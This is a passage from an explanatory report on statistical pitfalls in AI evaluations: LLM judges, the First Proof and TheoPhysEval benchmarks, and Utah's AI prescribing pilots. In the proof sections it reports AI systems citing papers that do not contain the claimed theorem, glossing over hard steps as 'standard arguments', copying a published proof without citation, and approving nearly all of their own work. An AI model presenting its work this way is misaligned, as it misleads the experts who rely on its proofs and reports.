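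Nyyssölä and colleagues used several raters for one step of their study and a single rater for another. LLMs first screened 3,233 abstracts and kept 569. Two authors then judged a sample of 386 abstracts, with a third settling disagreements, and compared their verdicts with the LLMs'. Later, one author judged 206 links and kept 83 as suitable tools. The researchers justify using a single rater by calling this a much more straightforward task with "no controversy". They may be right, and a second author could have checked this on a small random sample. If the two had agreed on all of 50 links, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of disagreement would have run from 0% to 7%, or from 0% to 17% with 20 links.

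How the evaluator draws the sample also affects the results. In the check on the abstracts, kappa was 0.84, and the LLMs found 91% of the papers that the human raters considered relevant. But half of the sample came from the abstracts that the LLMs had kept, which made up only 18% of the total. The published figures imply that 18 of the 193 rejected abstracts in the sample were relevant. If the same rate held for all 2,664 rejected abstracts, the LLMs missed about 250 relevant papers and found only about 68% of all the relevant ones. Missing that many matters little for a quick search that needs only some good tools, but it would be a serious problem for a review meant to be complete.

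#### Facts instead of judgements

Some marking needs no expert opinion. The infusion-pump case that Yu and colleagues used contains five labels that appear more than once, which breaks a rule of its notation. A reader can count how many of the five a review lists, and in one example GPT-4.1 found them all. Yu and colleagues report only that the models consistently found at least half of such duplicates. A table of these counts for each model would have added a result that anyone could verify to the 1-to-5 marks. An expert would still be needed to judge whether a review is useful.

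#### Published marks

Readers can find the difference of 0.45 points because Odu and colleagues printed each rater's average for each system and model. Yu and colleagues' tables combine the four cases, so they don't show whether DeepSeek-R1 led on all four or only one.

Readers can spot some mistakes from summary tables alone. In Raj's results, the chatbot averaged 0.80 on one dimension and 0.90 on another, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. At least three of its 60 scores must have been zeros or blanks counted as zeros. Replacing three zeros with ones would raise the overall average only from 1.23 to 1.28, which would not change the conclusion. Raj has published the individual ratings, so others should be able to find the cause.

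### High agreement with an LLM judge

Many evaluators now have an LLM mark thousands of outputs and people mark a small sample. If the two sets of marks agree well, the evaluators run statistical tests on all the LLM's marks. Arawjo simulated this practice and found that high agreement does not make it safe.

In the simulations, the two tools were equally good, so a valid test should have found a significant difference only 5% of the time. With ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail marks, higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

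This happens because random errors in a judge's marks hide small differences between tools, including false ones created by bias. A judge with few random errors can still slightly favour one tool, for example because its answers are longer, and the test will detect that preference more easily. The next table shows this for two equally good tools whose outputs vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point. Both judges add 0.2 points to one tool's marks, but one judge makes larger random errors.

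| | Noisy judge | Accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true quality | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| False positives with 200 outputs per tool | 20% | 48% |
| False positives with 1,000 outputs per tool | 70% | 99% |

More outputs make the problem worse. A human expert who marks consistently but prefers one tool would cause the same errors.

Arawjo also gives an example with a real LLM judge that reached "substantial agreement" with people. The researchers in the scenario combined several judges, used a separate validation set and had two people score a random subset, but the uncorrected marks still produced a highly significant but false result.

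#### Correcting the judge with human marks

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses the human marks to estimate the judge's bias. Suppose a judge's marks for 1,000 outputs from one tool average 3.9, and a person marks a random 50 of them. If the judge's marks on those 50 are on average 0.3 points higher than the person's, the corrected average is 3.6. The confidence interval must include the uncertainty in the 0.3, which is estimated from only 50 outputs. The evaluator needs human marks for each tool, since the judge's bias may differ between tools. The full method also gives the judge's marks less weight when they are less accurate.

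The judge's marks still add information after the correction. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human marks the combined data are worth:

effective human marks = h / (1 − ρ²(1 − h/N))

Here h is the number of outputs with human marks, N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. With 50 human marks and 1,000 outputs, a ρ² of 0.4 makes the data about as informative as 81 human marks, and a ρ² of 0.8 about as informative as 208. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. These figures are numbers of outputs, so they don't solve the problem of having too few independent cases.

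Human raters should mark at least 30 randomly chosen outputs per tool, and nobody should have used those outputs to adjust the judge's instructions. Arawjo wants researchers to apply the correction however closely the judge agrees with the raters. Even perfect agreement on 30 pass-or-fail marks is compatible with a judge that is wrong up to 12% of the time.

If one expert provides all the human marks, the corrected result reflects that expert's severity and preferences, and its interval doesn't account for them. Arawjo therefore recommends combining LLM and human marks only for qualities on which two people would substantially agree, and asks researchers who use several human raters to report how well the raters agreed.

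## Ten research problems and expert referees: First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on ten research problems at a time. Only a few specialists can mark a proof of a new mathematical statement, and checking one for a journal typically takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The project held three rounds in 2026 and changed the rules after each. The models from the first two rounds are out of date, so their scores matter here only as an example of results from a small test with careful marking and full records.

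### From an open challenge to a refereed test

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems | Open to anyone | Four | Five |
| Who ran them | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Who marked | Open discussion | About 30 referees | About 30 referees |
| Marks | None | One of four ratings | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |

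In February the organisers published ten statements from their own research and kept the proofs private. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that set the problems, limits the test to the last stage of research, proving a statement that someone has already formulated. Anyone could try the problems for a week, and mathematicians discussed the attempts on a message board.

The results were hard to interpret, partly because some people had helped their models. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment. If a model finds a correct proof in 30% of attempts, an expert who recognises a correct proof and can choose among four attempts will submit a correct one 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The organisers also found some solutions nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

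Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how they ran the June round themselves. Each system received all ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further human contact. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Thirty specialists, three per problem, met at Harvard for two days, and two or three of them marked each solution. They could ask each other about the mathematics but had to make their own judgments. The editors then read the reports and gave each solution a single rating:

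- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining objections concern style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** a flaw in the argument needs significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

A solution passed if it was flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees asked what counted as minor, the editors told them to consider whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without checking the correction themselves. The editors also told referees to rate a correct and comprehensible proof as needing minor revisions at worst, however bad its writing or citations.

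### Seventeen passes among 39 solutions

One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check it. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the editors' ratings and the human effort that each problem's contributors reported or estimated before the test.

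| Problem | Human effort | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Short if one knows a related proof, otherwise perhaps years | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | No time given | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Two weeks, part-time | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
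| 5. Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | 4–5 months | No solution | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | No time given | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | No time given | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
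| Passes | | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, points out that this is a total across systems, not a 70% score for any one of them. The total can rise but not fall as more systems enter. The 39 solutions are also not independent observations, because they cover only ten problems and three of the systems used the same main model.

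The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five problems, although the harness cost $4,799 to run and ChatGPT cost $117. One may still be better than the other, because with only ten shared problems the Bonett-Price interval for the gap between their pass rates runs from −0.23 to 0.23. ProofCouncil's lead over ChatGPT is also uncertain. On the nine problems both attempted, it passed two that ChatGPT failed and failed none that ChatGPT passed, which gives p = 0.5 in a sign test.

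### Why the best system got "six or seven"

Scientific American reported that ProofCouncil got six or seven problems right and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "four to five", and attributed the ranges to some answers being on the edge of the threshold for minor revisions. The published recommendations suggest another explanation, because no referee recommended major revisions for either system's passing solutions or minor revisions for its failing ones.

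The more likely reason is Problem 6, for which ProofCouncil submitted nothing because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have produced a flawless proof. ProofCouncil was built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved the problem, and it did at least as well as ChatGPT on the other nine.

| Treatment of Problem 6 | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
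|---|---|---|
| Count the missing solution as a failure | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Leave the problem out for both | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Assume that ProofCouncil would have passed | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

These three rules reproduce both ranges. *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares the systems on nine problems. In its October announcement, First Proof (2026) wrote that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in the previous batch. That implies seven in June, one more than the number of passes in the June table. As with the server errors in LangChain's tests, scores calculated under different rules measure different things, so a reader can only compare scores that use the same rule.

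The choice of pass mark affects the scores much more than Problem 6 does. If only flawless proofs had counted, ProofCouncil would have scored 2, UCLA 1, ChatGPT 2 and Momus 0. If proofs needing major revisions had also counted, the scores would have been 7, 6, 6 and 1. A claim that AI solved "60%" of the problems therefore depends on how much revision a proof can need and still count as solved.

### Where the referees disagreed

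*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists each referee's recommendations in a table. The referees all chose the same category for 30 of the 39 solutions. According to the table, they split between flawless and minor revisions on six of the other nine. But for two of those six, both on Problem 1, the editors wrote in their summaries that the referees unanimously recommended minor revisions. The next table shows how the editors settled two of the six splits and the three in which a referee recommended major revisions.

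| Solution | Referees | Editors |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Problem 7 | Minor, minor, major | Minor |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Problem 7 | Flawless, minor, minor | Flawless |
| Momus, Problem 7 | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
| ProofCouncil, Problem 8 | Major, major, reject | Reject |
| ProofCouncil, Problem 4 | Major, reject | Reject |

The editors did not set ratings by majority vote. On Problem 7, ChatGPT and Momus received the same three recommendations but different ratings, and the editors' summary criticises Momus for notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect. On Problem 8, two of three referees wanted major revisions, but the editors rejected the proof. It relied on a "fact" that the system claimed to have found in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and had spent a long time looking for a way to prove it.

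Only UCLA's solution to Problem 7 divided referees over whether it should pass. They agreed that its arguments were correct but that it was too badly written to publish. Under the rule about writing, it therefore needed only minor revisions. Without that rule, UCLA might have had four passes instead of five.

The referees agreed unanimously on whether each of the other 38 solutions passed. They agreed far more than the ten raters in Raj's study of student supervision, probably because a proof has a clearer standard of correctness. This is weaker evidence than 38 independent checks, though, because the same three people, suggested by the problem's author, reviewed all the solutions to a problem and could talk to each other. One referee of Problem 2 complained that a solution, which still passed, omitted "mine" from its citations. The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed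 the problem.

Other researchers now use the referee reports to test how well AI can grade proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) leaves out one error-prone system and keeps only solutions on which the referees agreed. Requiring agreement makes the answer key more reliable but removes the cases that experts found hardest to judge. If agreement means choosing the same category, it excludes every solution to Problem 7.

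#### The same problems with a model as marker

Jiang and colleagues ran their own system, Ansatz, on the ten June problems in September and recorded ten passes. This figure isn't comparable to ProofCouncil's six. Ansatz used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the human solutions had been public for three months, although the researchers turned off web access. Ansatz also had more than one session on two of the problems. Most importantly, no referee marked the proofs. A separate agent, running on the same model that wrote them, accepted nine as complete, and the tenth pass was for a partial answer to Problem 3.

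Their paper also gives a reason for caution when models review their own work. In one experiment, the agents that wrote intermediate results also reviewed them, and accepted 828 of 831. A fresh reviewer, also a model, then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The researchers had not chosen the 206 at random, so the 20 rejections can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. But the check did reduce the headline count of apparently solved problems from seven to six.

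### What six out of ten says about research problems

The Wilson interval for six passes in ten runs from 0.31 to 0.83. If the ten problems were a random sample of research problems, the result would be compatible with a system that solves a third of all research problems or with one that solves four fifths. But nobody has a list of all research problems to sample from, and Abouzaid and colleagues chose their ten in several steps.

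The organisers asked mathematicians, mostly in the United States, for solved but unpublished problems that needed a "nonstandard insight" and had a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors then tried their problems on several models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten problems eventually used. Two other candidates were dropped because a model immediately reduced one to a known result and a model's search found a paper from which the other followed quickly. Finally, the organisers balanced the set by field, geography and difficulty.

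If the two dropped problems had stayed in, ProofCouncil would have passed between 6 and 8 of 12, or 50% to 67%. The upper figure is more likely, since models had already found the way to both answers. Mathematicians who knew that the organisers wanted problems beyond current models presumably didn't offer ones they considered routine, and the effect of this on the results is unknown.

Other steps made the problems easier than much of research. Every problem had a solution, and the solutions were fairly short. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead used 68 open problems, picked for their interest and difficulty, and required answers that the proof checker Lean could verify. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of these problems, but it passed seven of ten in First Proof's October round. The two tests differ in more than their choice of problems, and neither 3% nor 70% is the share of all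 research problems that AI can solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures sampled at random from a collection, so a confidence interval applies to a defined population, which is that collection.

#### Selecting problems that a model has failed

Keeping only the problems a model failed also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 candidate problems. It tries each once and solves ten, which the evaluator discards. Its score on the remaining ten is zero. If the same model tries those ten again, it will solve about five, so it appears to have improved from 0% to 50% even though the model hasn't changed.

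The June round can't show how much better GPT-5.5 Pro was than the models in the preliminary test, because it used only problems on which those models had scored zero. This filter may also have put Momus at a disadvantage, since Momus was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had failed. GPT-5.5 Pro had not taken the preliminary test because it wasn't available under the required privacy terms. The disadvantage was probably small, as only two problems were discarded. Separately, Momus's developers reported that at least four calls showed signs of a technical fault that had corrupted the run.

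### What the percentage hides

Scientific American graded the June results "C–" in its headline. The results on each problem are more informative than a single grade, and ten problems are few enough to describe individually.

Three systems passed Problem 2 by adapting Schwartz's published proof of a similar result. ProofCouncil copied some parts almost line by line, down to the labels, without citing the paper. The editors noted that a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this. Schwartz had written before the test that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own, and none of the systems produced one. By contrast, ProofCouncil solved Problem 5 in a new way and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution. All three referees called it flawless. Each solution counts as one pass, although the two are evidence of different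 abilities.

The failures differed just as much. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a theorem that was essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove. It cited an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, which doesn't contain that theorem. ProofCouncil made real progress on the same problem and clearly marked its proof as incomplete. Both solutions count as zero, but a mathematician would waste hours on ChatGPT's and might be able to use part of ProofCouncil's.

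Problem 3 does not fit the pass-or-fail scale well. The task is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality holds, and even the human solution settles only part of the range. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for a new family of values, p = 2/k, but missed a known result that would have covered every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. All three referees recommended minor revisions, but a marker comparing the answer with the human one might have failed it.

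Human effort was also a poor guide to what these systems could do, at least for two of the problems. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months, but two systems solved it flawlessly. Guth had needed about two weeks of part-time work for Problem 4, and no system came close. Abouzaid and colleagues suggest that similarity to published work mattered more. That fits Problem 2 but not ProofCouncil's new proof for Problem 5. Testing it would require problems chosen to vary in how closely they resemble the literature.

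The referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest one, often by claiming that it followed from "standard arguments" or by citing a source that did not support it. A reader of an AI proof should therefore check the hardest step and its citations first, which would not be clear from a 60% pass rate alone.

### The third batch

The October round kept the 24-hour limit, the anonymous solutions and the two or three referees per solution. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the organisers tested five systems on problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. The main change was that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with missing citations no longer had to go in the same category as one with a small error.

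Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. Incorrect proofs could receive negative scores, while a blank or an admitted partial result received zero. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one gains, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be right.

| System | Main model | Passes out of 10 | Wilson interval |
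|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | 0.60–0.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0.40–0.89 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0.17–0.69 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0.11–0.60 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0.00–0.28 |

A blank and a wrong proof still have the same effect on the pass counts. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, submitted only five solutions, and three passed, so it gave referees at most two bad proofs to read. Humanize, the first entrant built on a model that anyone can download, submitted ten solutions, all with major errors. The averages with negative scores reflect this difference.

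First Proof presented the results as an improvement because ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. Both entries used newer models, and other evidence makes an improvement very likely, but these results cannot establish it. Each round had only ten problems, and the problems differed between rounds. Fisher's test gives p = 0.65 for OpenAI's rise from 5 to 7 problems solved. The change in marking makes the comparison less certain still, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds into a single success rate.

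ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra is no more certain, even though both worked on the same problems. ProofCouncil failed one problem and Astra failed three. If Astra also failed the one ProofCouncil failed, their results differ on two problems, both in ProofCouncil's favour, and a sign test gives p = 0.5. If Astra solved it, they differ on four, three of them in ProofCouncil's favour, and p = 0.63. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, against $36 for Astra alone. The separate scores give another reason to pay more, since First Proof reports adequate citations in 7 of ProofCouncil's 10 solutions and only 4 of Astra's.

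### When the reference answers are wrong

Referees who read a whole proof can accept one that differs from the human solution, whereas a test that compares final answers depends on its answer key. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists and reduced each result to numbers that a program could check. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Unlike the First Proof organisers, they did not exclude problems that a model could solve.

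With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right (Wilson interval 0.90 to 1.00). Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several more answers wrong, then consulted the experts who had contributed the problems. In each of these cases, the expert's solution contained a subtle error, and Astra's answer was right according to the corrected solution.

They do not say how many answers "several" was, but if k reference answers were wrong and Astra got those k problems right, its first score would have been 49 − k. The table also shows the expected first score of GLM 5.3, which solved 21 problems, if the wrong references were randomly distributed among the 49 problems Astra solved.

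| Wrong references | GPT-6 Astra's first score | Astra's apparent errors | GLM 5.3's expected first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1 | 42% |
| 1 | 96% | 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 92% | 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 88% | 6 | 38% |

Five wrong references would have lowered Astra's score by ten points and GLM's by only about four. A wrong reference lowers a tool's score only if the tool had the right answer, so the most accurate tools lose the most points. Astra's error count would have risen sixfold, from 1 to 6, and GLM's by about 7%, from 29 to 31.

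If a tool's true accuracy is a and a share e of the reference answers is wrong, its expected score is a(1 − e), provided that it never makes the same mistake as the reference. With 10% of the references wrong, even a perfect tool would score 90%, so several tools might level off near 90% and appear to have reached the limit of their ability. Chandra and colleagues note that pass rates on their problems are higher than on some other physics benchmarks, even though their problems seem harder, and cite recent work suggesting that some of those benchmarks contain marking errors.

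As with LangChain's marking, the confidence interval does not account for errors in the reference answers. With three wrong references, Astra would have scored 46 out of 50, and the Wilson interval for that score, 0.81 to 0.97, excludes its corrected score of 0.98. Opus 5.5 also scored 46 with the corrected key, so correcting the key only for Opus would have made the two agents appear tied. Even with the key corrected for both, the evidence for Astra's lead is weak. Astra solved every problem Opus solved and three more, which gives p = 0.25 in a sign test, and each agent ran only once.

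#### Checking both kinds of mark

An evaluator who re-examines only the answers marked wrong can only raise the score. Suppose five references are wrong, and the tool answered four of those problems correctly but made the same mistake as the expert on the fifth. Re-checking its apparent errors would recover the four marks but leave the undeserved pass in place. A tool and an expert rarely reach the same wrong number by accident, but they may if both rely on the same faulty formula, and some of the TheoPhysEval experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. To catch shared mistakes, a second expert can re-solve a random sample of the problems the tool passed. Even if ten such checks found no error, up to 31% of those references could still be wrong, so a claim of near-perfect accuracy needs a larger sample.

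Ambiguous questions cause similar errors. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two prompts that did not fully specify their conventions, and they accepted every convention the agents had used. With a stricter answer key, an agent could have lost up to two marks. The one problem Astra failed, which no other agent solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Its solution depends on what Chandra and colleagues call "some play on the terms in the prompt". Astra scored 49 out of 50, so the wording of this problem accounts for all of its measured error.

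Some of the 50 problems are also linked. GLM 5.3 scored 26 without web access and only 21 with it, largely because in the run with web access it made a sign error early in a set of connected problems on electronic structure and carried it through the rest. Scoring those problems separately counts one mistake several times, which is the same pseudo-replication as in the grouped reading questions. One such error could have lowered Astra's score from 98% to about 90%.

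## The first hundred patients: AI prescribing pilots in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a digital health start-up, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Physicians check less of the AI's work at each stage if they mostly agree with it and no patient comes to serious harm. The case for relaxing the checks therefore depends on how much one can infer from a record without failures.

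The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for Nolla for 12 months but does not endorse the technology. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adults verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI may prescribe only medicines applied to the skin. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app scores acne severity and that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor.

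Neither account mentions a language model. The questionnaire or the treatment plan might use one, but analysing photographs does not require it. The statistics are the same whether or not the tool uses a language model.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
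| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

ABC News reports Nolla's own terms for reaching the next stage, which are 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, so that stage may end at a total of 500 patients or about 600.

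### No failures in 100 patients

Suppose every patient has the same probability p of a serious error. The probability that one patient escapes it is 1 − p, and the probability that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a pilot has no errors in 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty pilots of this size would be error-free.

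Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It is a one-sided bound, which suits a question about how high the error rate might be. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval would put the upper limit for 100 patients at 3.6%.

| Patients without an error | Exact bound | 3/n | Chance that an error affecting 1 in 2,000 does not appear |
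|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 95% |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.2% | 88% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.24% | 54% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column shows how little the early stages reveal about rare errors. Suppose the app makes a dangerous mistake, such as overlooking an allergy, for one patient in 2,000. It would have a 95% chance of treating the first 100 patients without making that mistake and a 78% chance of treating the first 500 without making it. If it treated 100,000 people, about 50 would be affected. For a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, the pilot would need about 6,000 patients, or three times 2,000.

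Common errors are much more likely than rare ones to appear in the first 100 patients. An error that affects one patient in 20 has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once.

Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none had contained a serious error, the bound would be 0.03%, low enough to rule out an error rate of one in 2,000. But KSL does not report how many errors the company found, who judged the cases or whether they resembled what patients send in from their phones.

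Nolla chose acne partly because treating it is low-risk, and creams seldom cause serious harm. Even a careless prescriber limited to acne creams could probably treat 100 patients without a serious adverse event, so meeting that target does little to distinguish a good system from a bad one. Counting wrong diagnoses and unsuitable prescriptions would be more informative.

### What the bound assumes

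The formula assumes that patients are independent and have the same risk. But an image-based system may fail repeatedly on one kind of patient. Suppose it often misjudges acne on dark skin, and 10 of the first 100 patients have dark skin. If all 100 patients do well, the upper bound is 3% for the whole sample but 26% for patients with dark skin. An evaluator therefore needs to report the number of patients in each important group.

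The bound also covers only errors that the reviewers notice. If they notice half of all serious errors, a clean record limits the rate of noticed errors to 3%, which allows a true rate of about 6%. To check whether a clean record reflects inattentive reviewing, the evaluator can plant prescriptions with known mistakes among the real ones and measure how many the reviewers miss.

Finally, later patients and versions of the tool have to resemble the earlier ones. People who sign up in the first weeks may be younger, healthier or more careful with their photographs than later patients. Fadul hopes to admit patients from the age of 13, and results from adults would be weak evidence of how the tool performs for teenagers. A software update can also introduce errors that the earlier version did not make.

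### Review before and after the prescription

In stage one, physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so patient outcomes are a poor measure of the AI. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 2% of cases and each of the two physicians independently catches 90% of them. Only one error in a hundred gets past both, so 0.02% of patients receive a dangerous prescription. There is a 98% chance that none of the 100 patients receives one, although the AI alone would have made about two serious errors. A better measure is the number of serious errors in the AI's original recommendations, including those the physicians corrected.

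In stage two, patients receive whatever the AI prescribes, so their outcomes reflect its decisions. A physician who reviews the case a few days later may also know about an early side effect. But the patient may have been using the wrong medicine for up to a week before the review. The reviewer may also be more reluctant to object to a prescription that the patient has already started, or more inclined to approve it if the patient seems well.

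Both kinds of review miss harms that develop slowly and anything absent from the file. If the questionnaire omits a relevant illness, the reviewer reading the answers has no reason to suspect it. A physician who examined some patients without seeing the AI's recommendation could find such omissions and would not be influenced by the recommendation.

Stage three is even worse at catching errors that cause no immediate side effect and no escalation, because physicians review only a tenth of those cases. With an error rate of one in 2,000, reviewers would on average find the first error after 20,000 patients, by which time about ten would have been affected.

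### The earlier pilot for renewals

Nolla's pilot followed one by Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to tell users they are interacting with generative AI. It also provides for an LLM to review all patient conversations for safety.

The agreement set higher thresholds than Nolla's. Physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy received them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of all renewals each month. The agreement listed benchmarks, such as agreement between physicians and the AI, but set no values that the system had to reach.

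The company supported its proposal with a study of 500 urgent-care cases, co-authored by its two founders. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, the treatment plans matched in 99.2%, and the study found no "clinical hallucinations". By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit for the hallucination rate in similar cases is about 0.6%. The study provides only indirect evidence about renewals, because urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, whereas a renewal requires checking whether a long-term medicine still works, whether the dose is right and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests.

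#### Patients, prescriptions and medicines

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state office has since changed the threshold for the second phase. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions, where previously 250 in total were enough. This is a substantial improvement, because with 191 medicines on the list, 250 patients would have provided little more than one case per medicine on average, and a clean record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence about antidepressants.

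The new rule counts prescriptions, while the original agreement counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come back almost at once for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 people, and each person's two prescriptions were always both right or both wrong, counting them separately would be pseudo-replication. With no errors found, the upper bound on the error rate would be 2.4%, not 1.2%.

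Fierce Healthcare also reports that physicians check 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas under the agreement they check all of them. For 1,000 patients, a 10% check would mean about 100 reviews, and if those found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

#### The first results

According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

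The second figure could not be lower than the first, because the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had objected. Having a second physician also check a sample of the approved cases would have revealed approvals they questioned. The choice of figure matters because Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% target at 91% but meet it at 97%. Nolla's first stage also has two reviewers, and the published accounts of its target do not include a rule for counting cases on which they disagree. If each physician independently agreed with the AI on 95% of patients, both would agree on about 90% and at least one on 99.75%.

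With a sample of 100, reaching the 95% target is also partly a matter of luck. If there is one agreed verdict per patient, a system whose true agreement rate is exactly 95% has a 62% chance of reaching the target, and one with a true rate of 90% has a 6% chance. The agreement rate also doesn't measure severity, since a dangerous disagreement counts the same as a trivial one. Doctronic did rate the risk of its disagreements, and the state office's status update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and no serious safety incidents. The update doesn't give the number of patients, so a reader cannot calculate a bound from it.

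The company's own physicians, who have a stake in the result, did these reviews. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair standard for routine judgements, but physicians who rely on the same incomplete file can agree and still be wrong.

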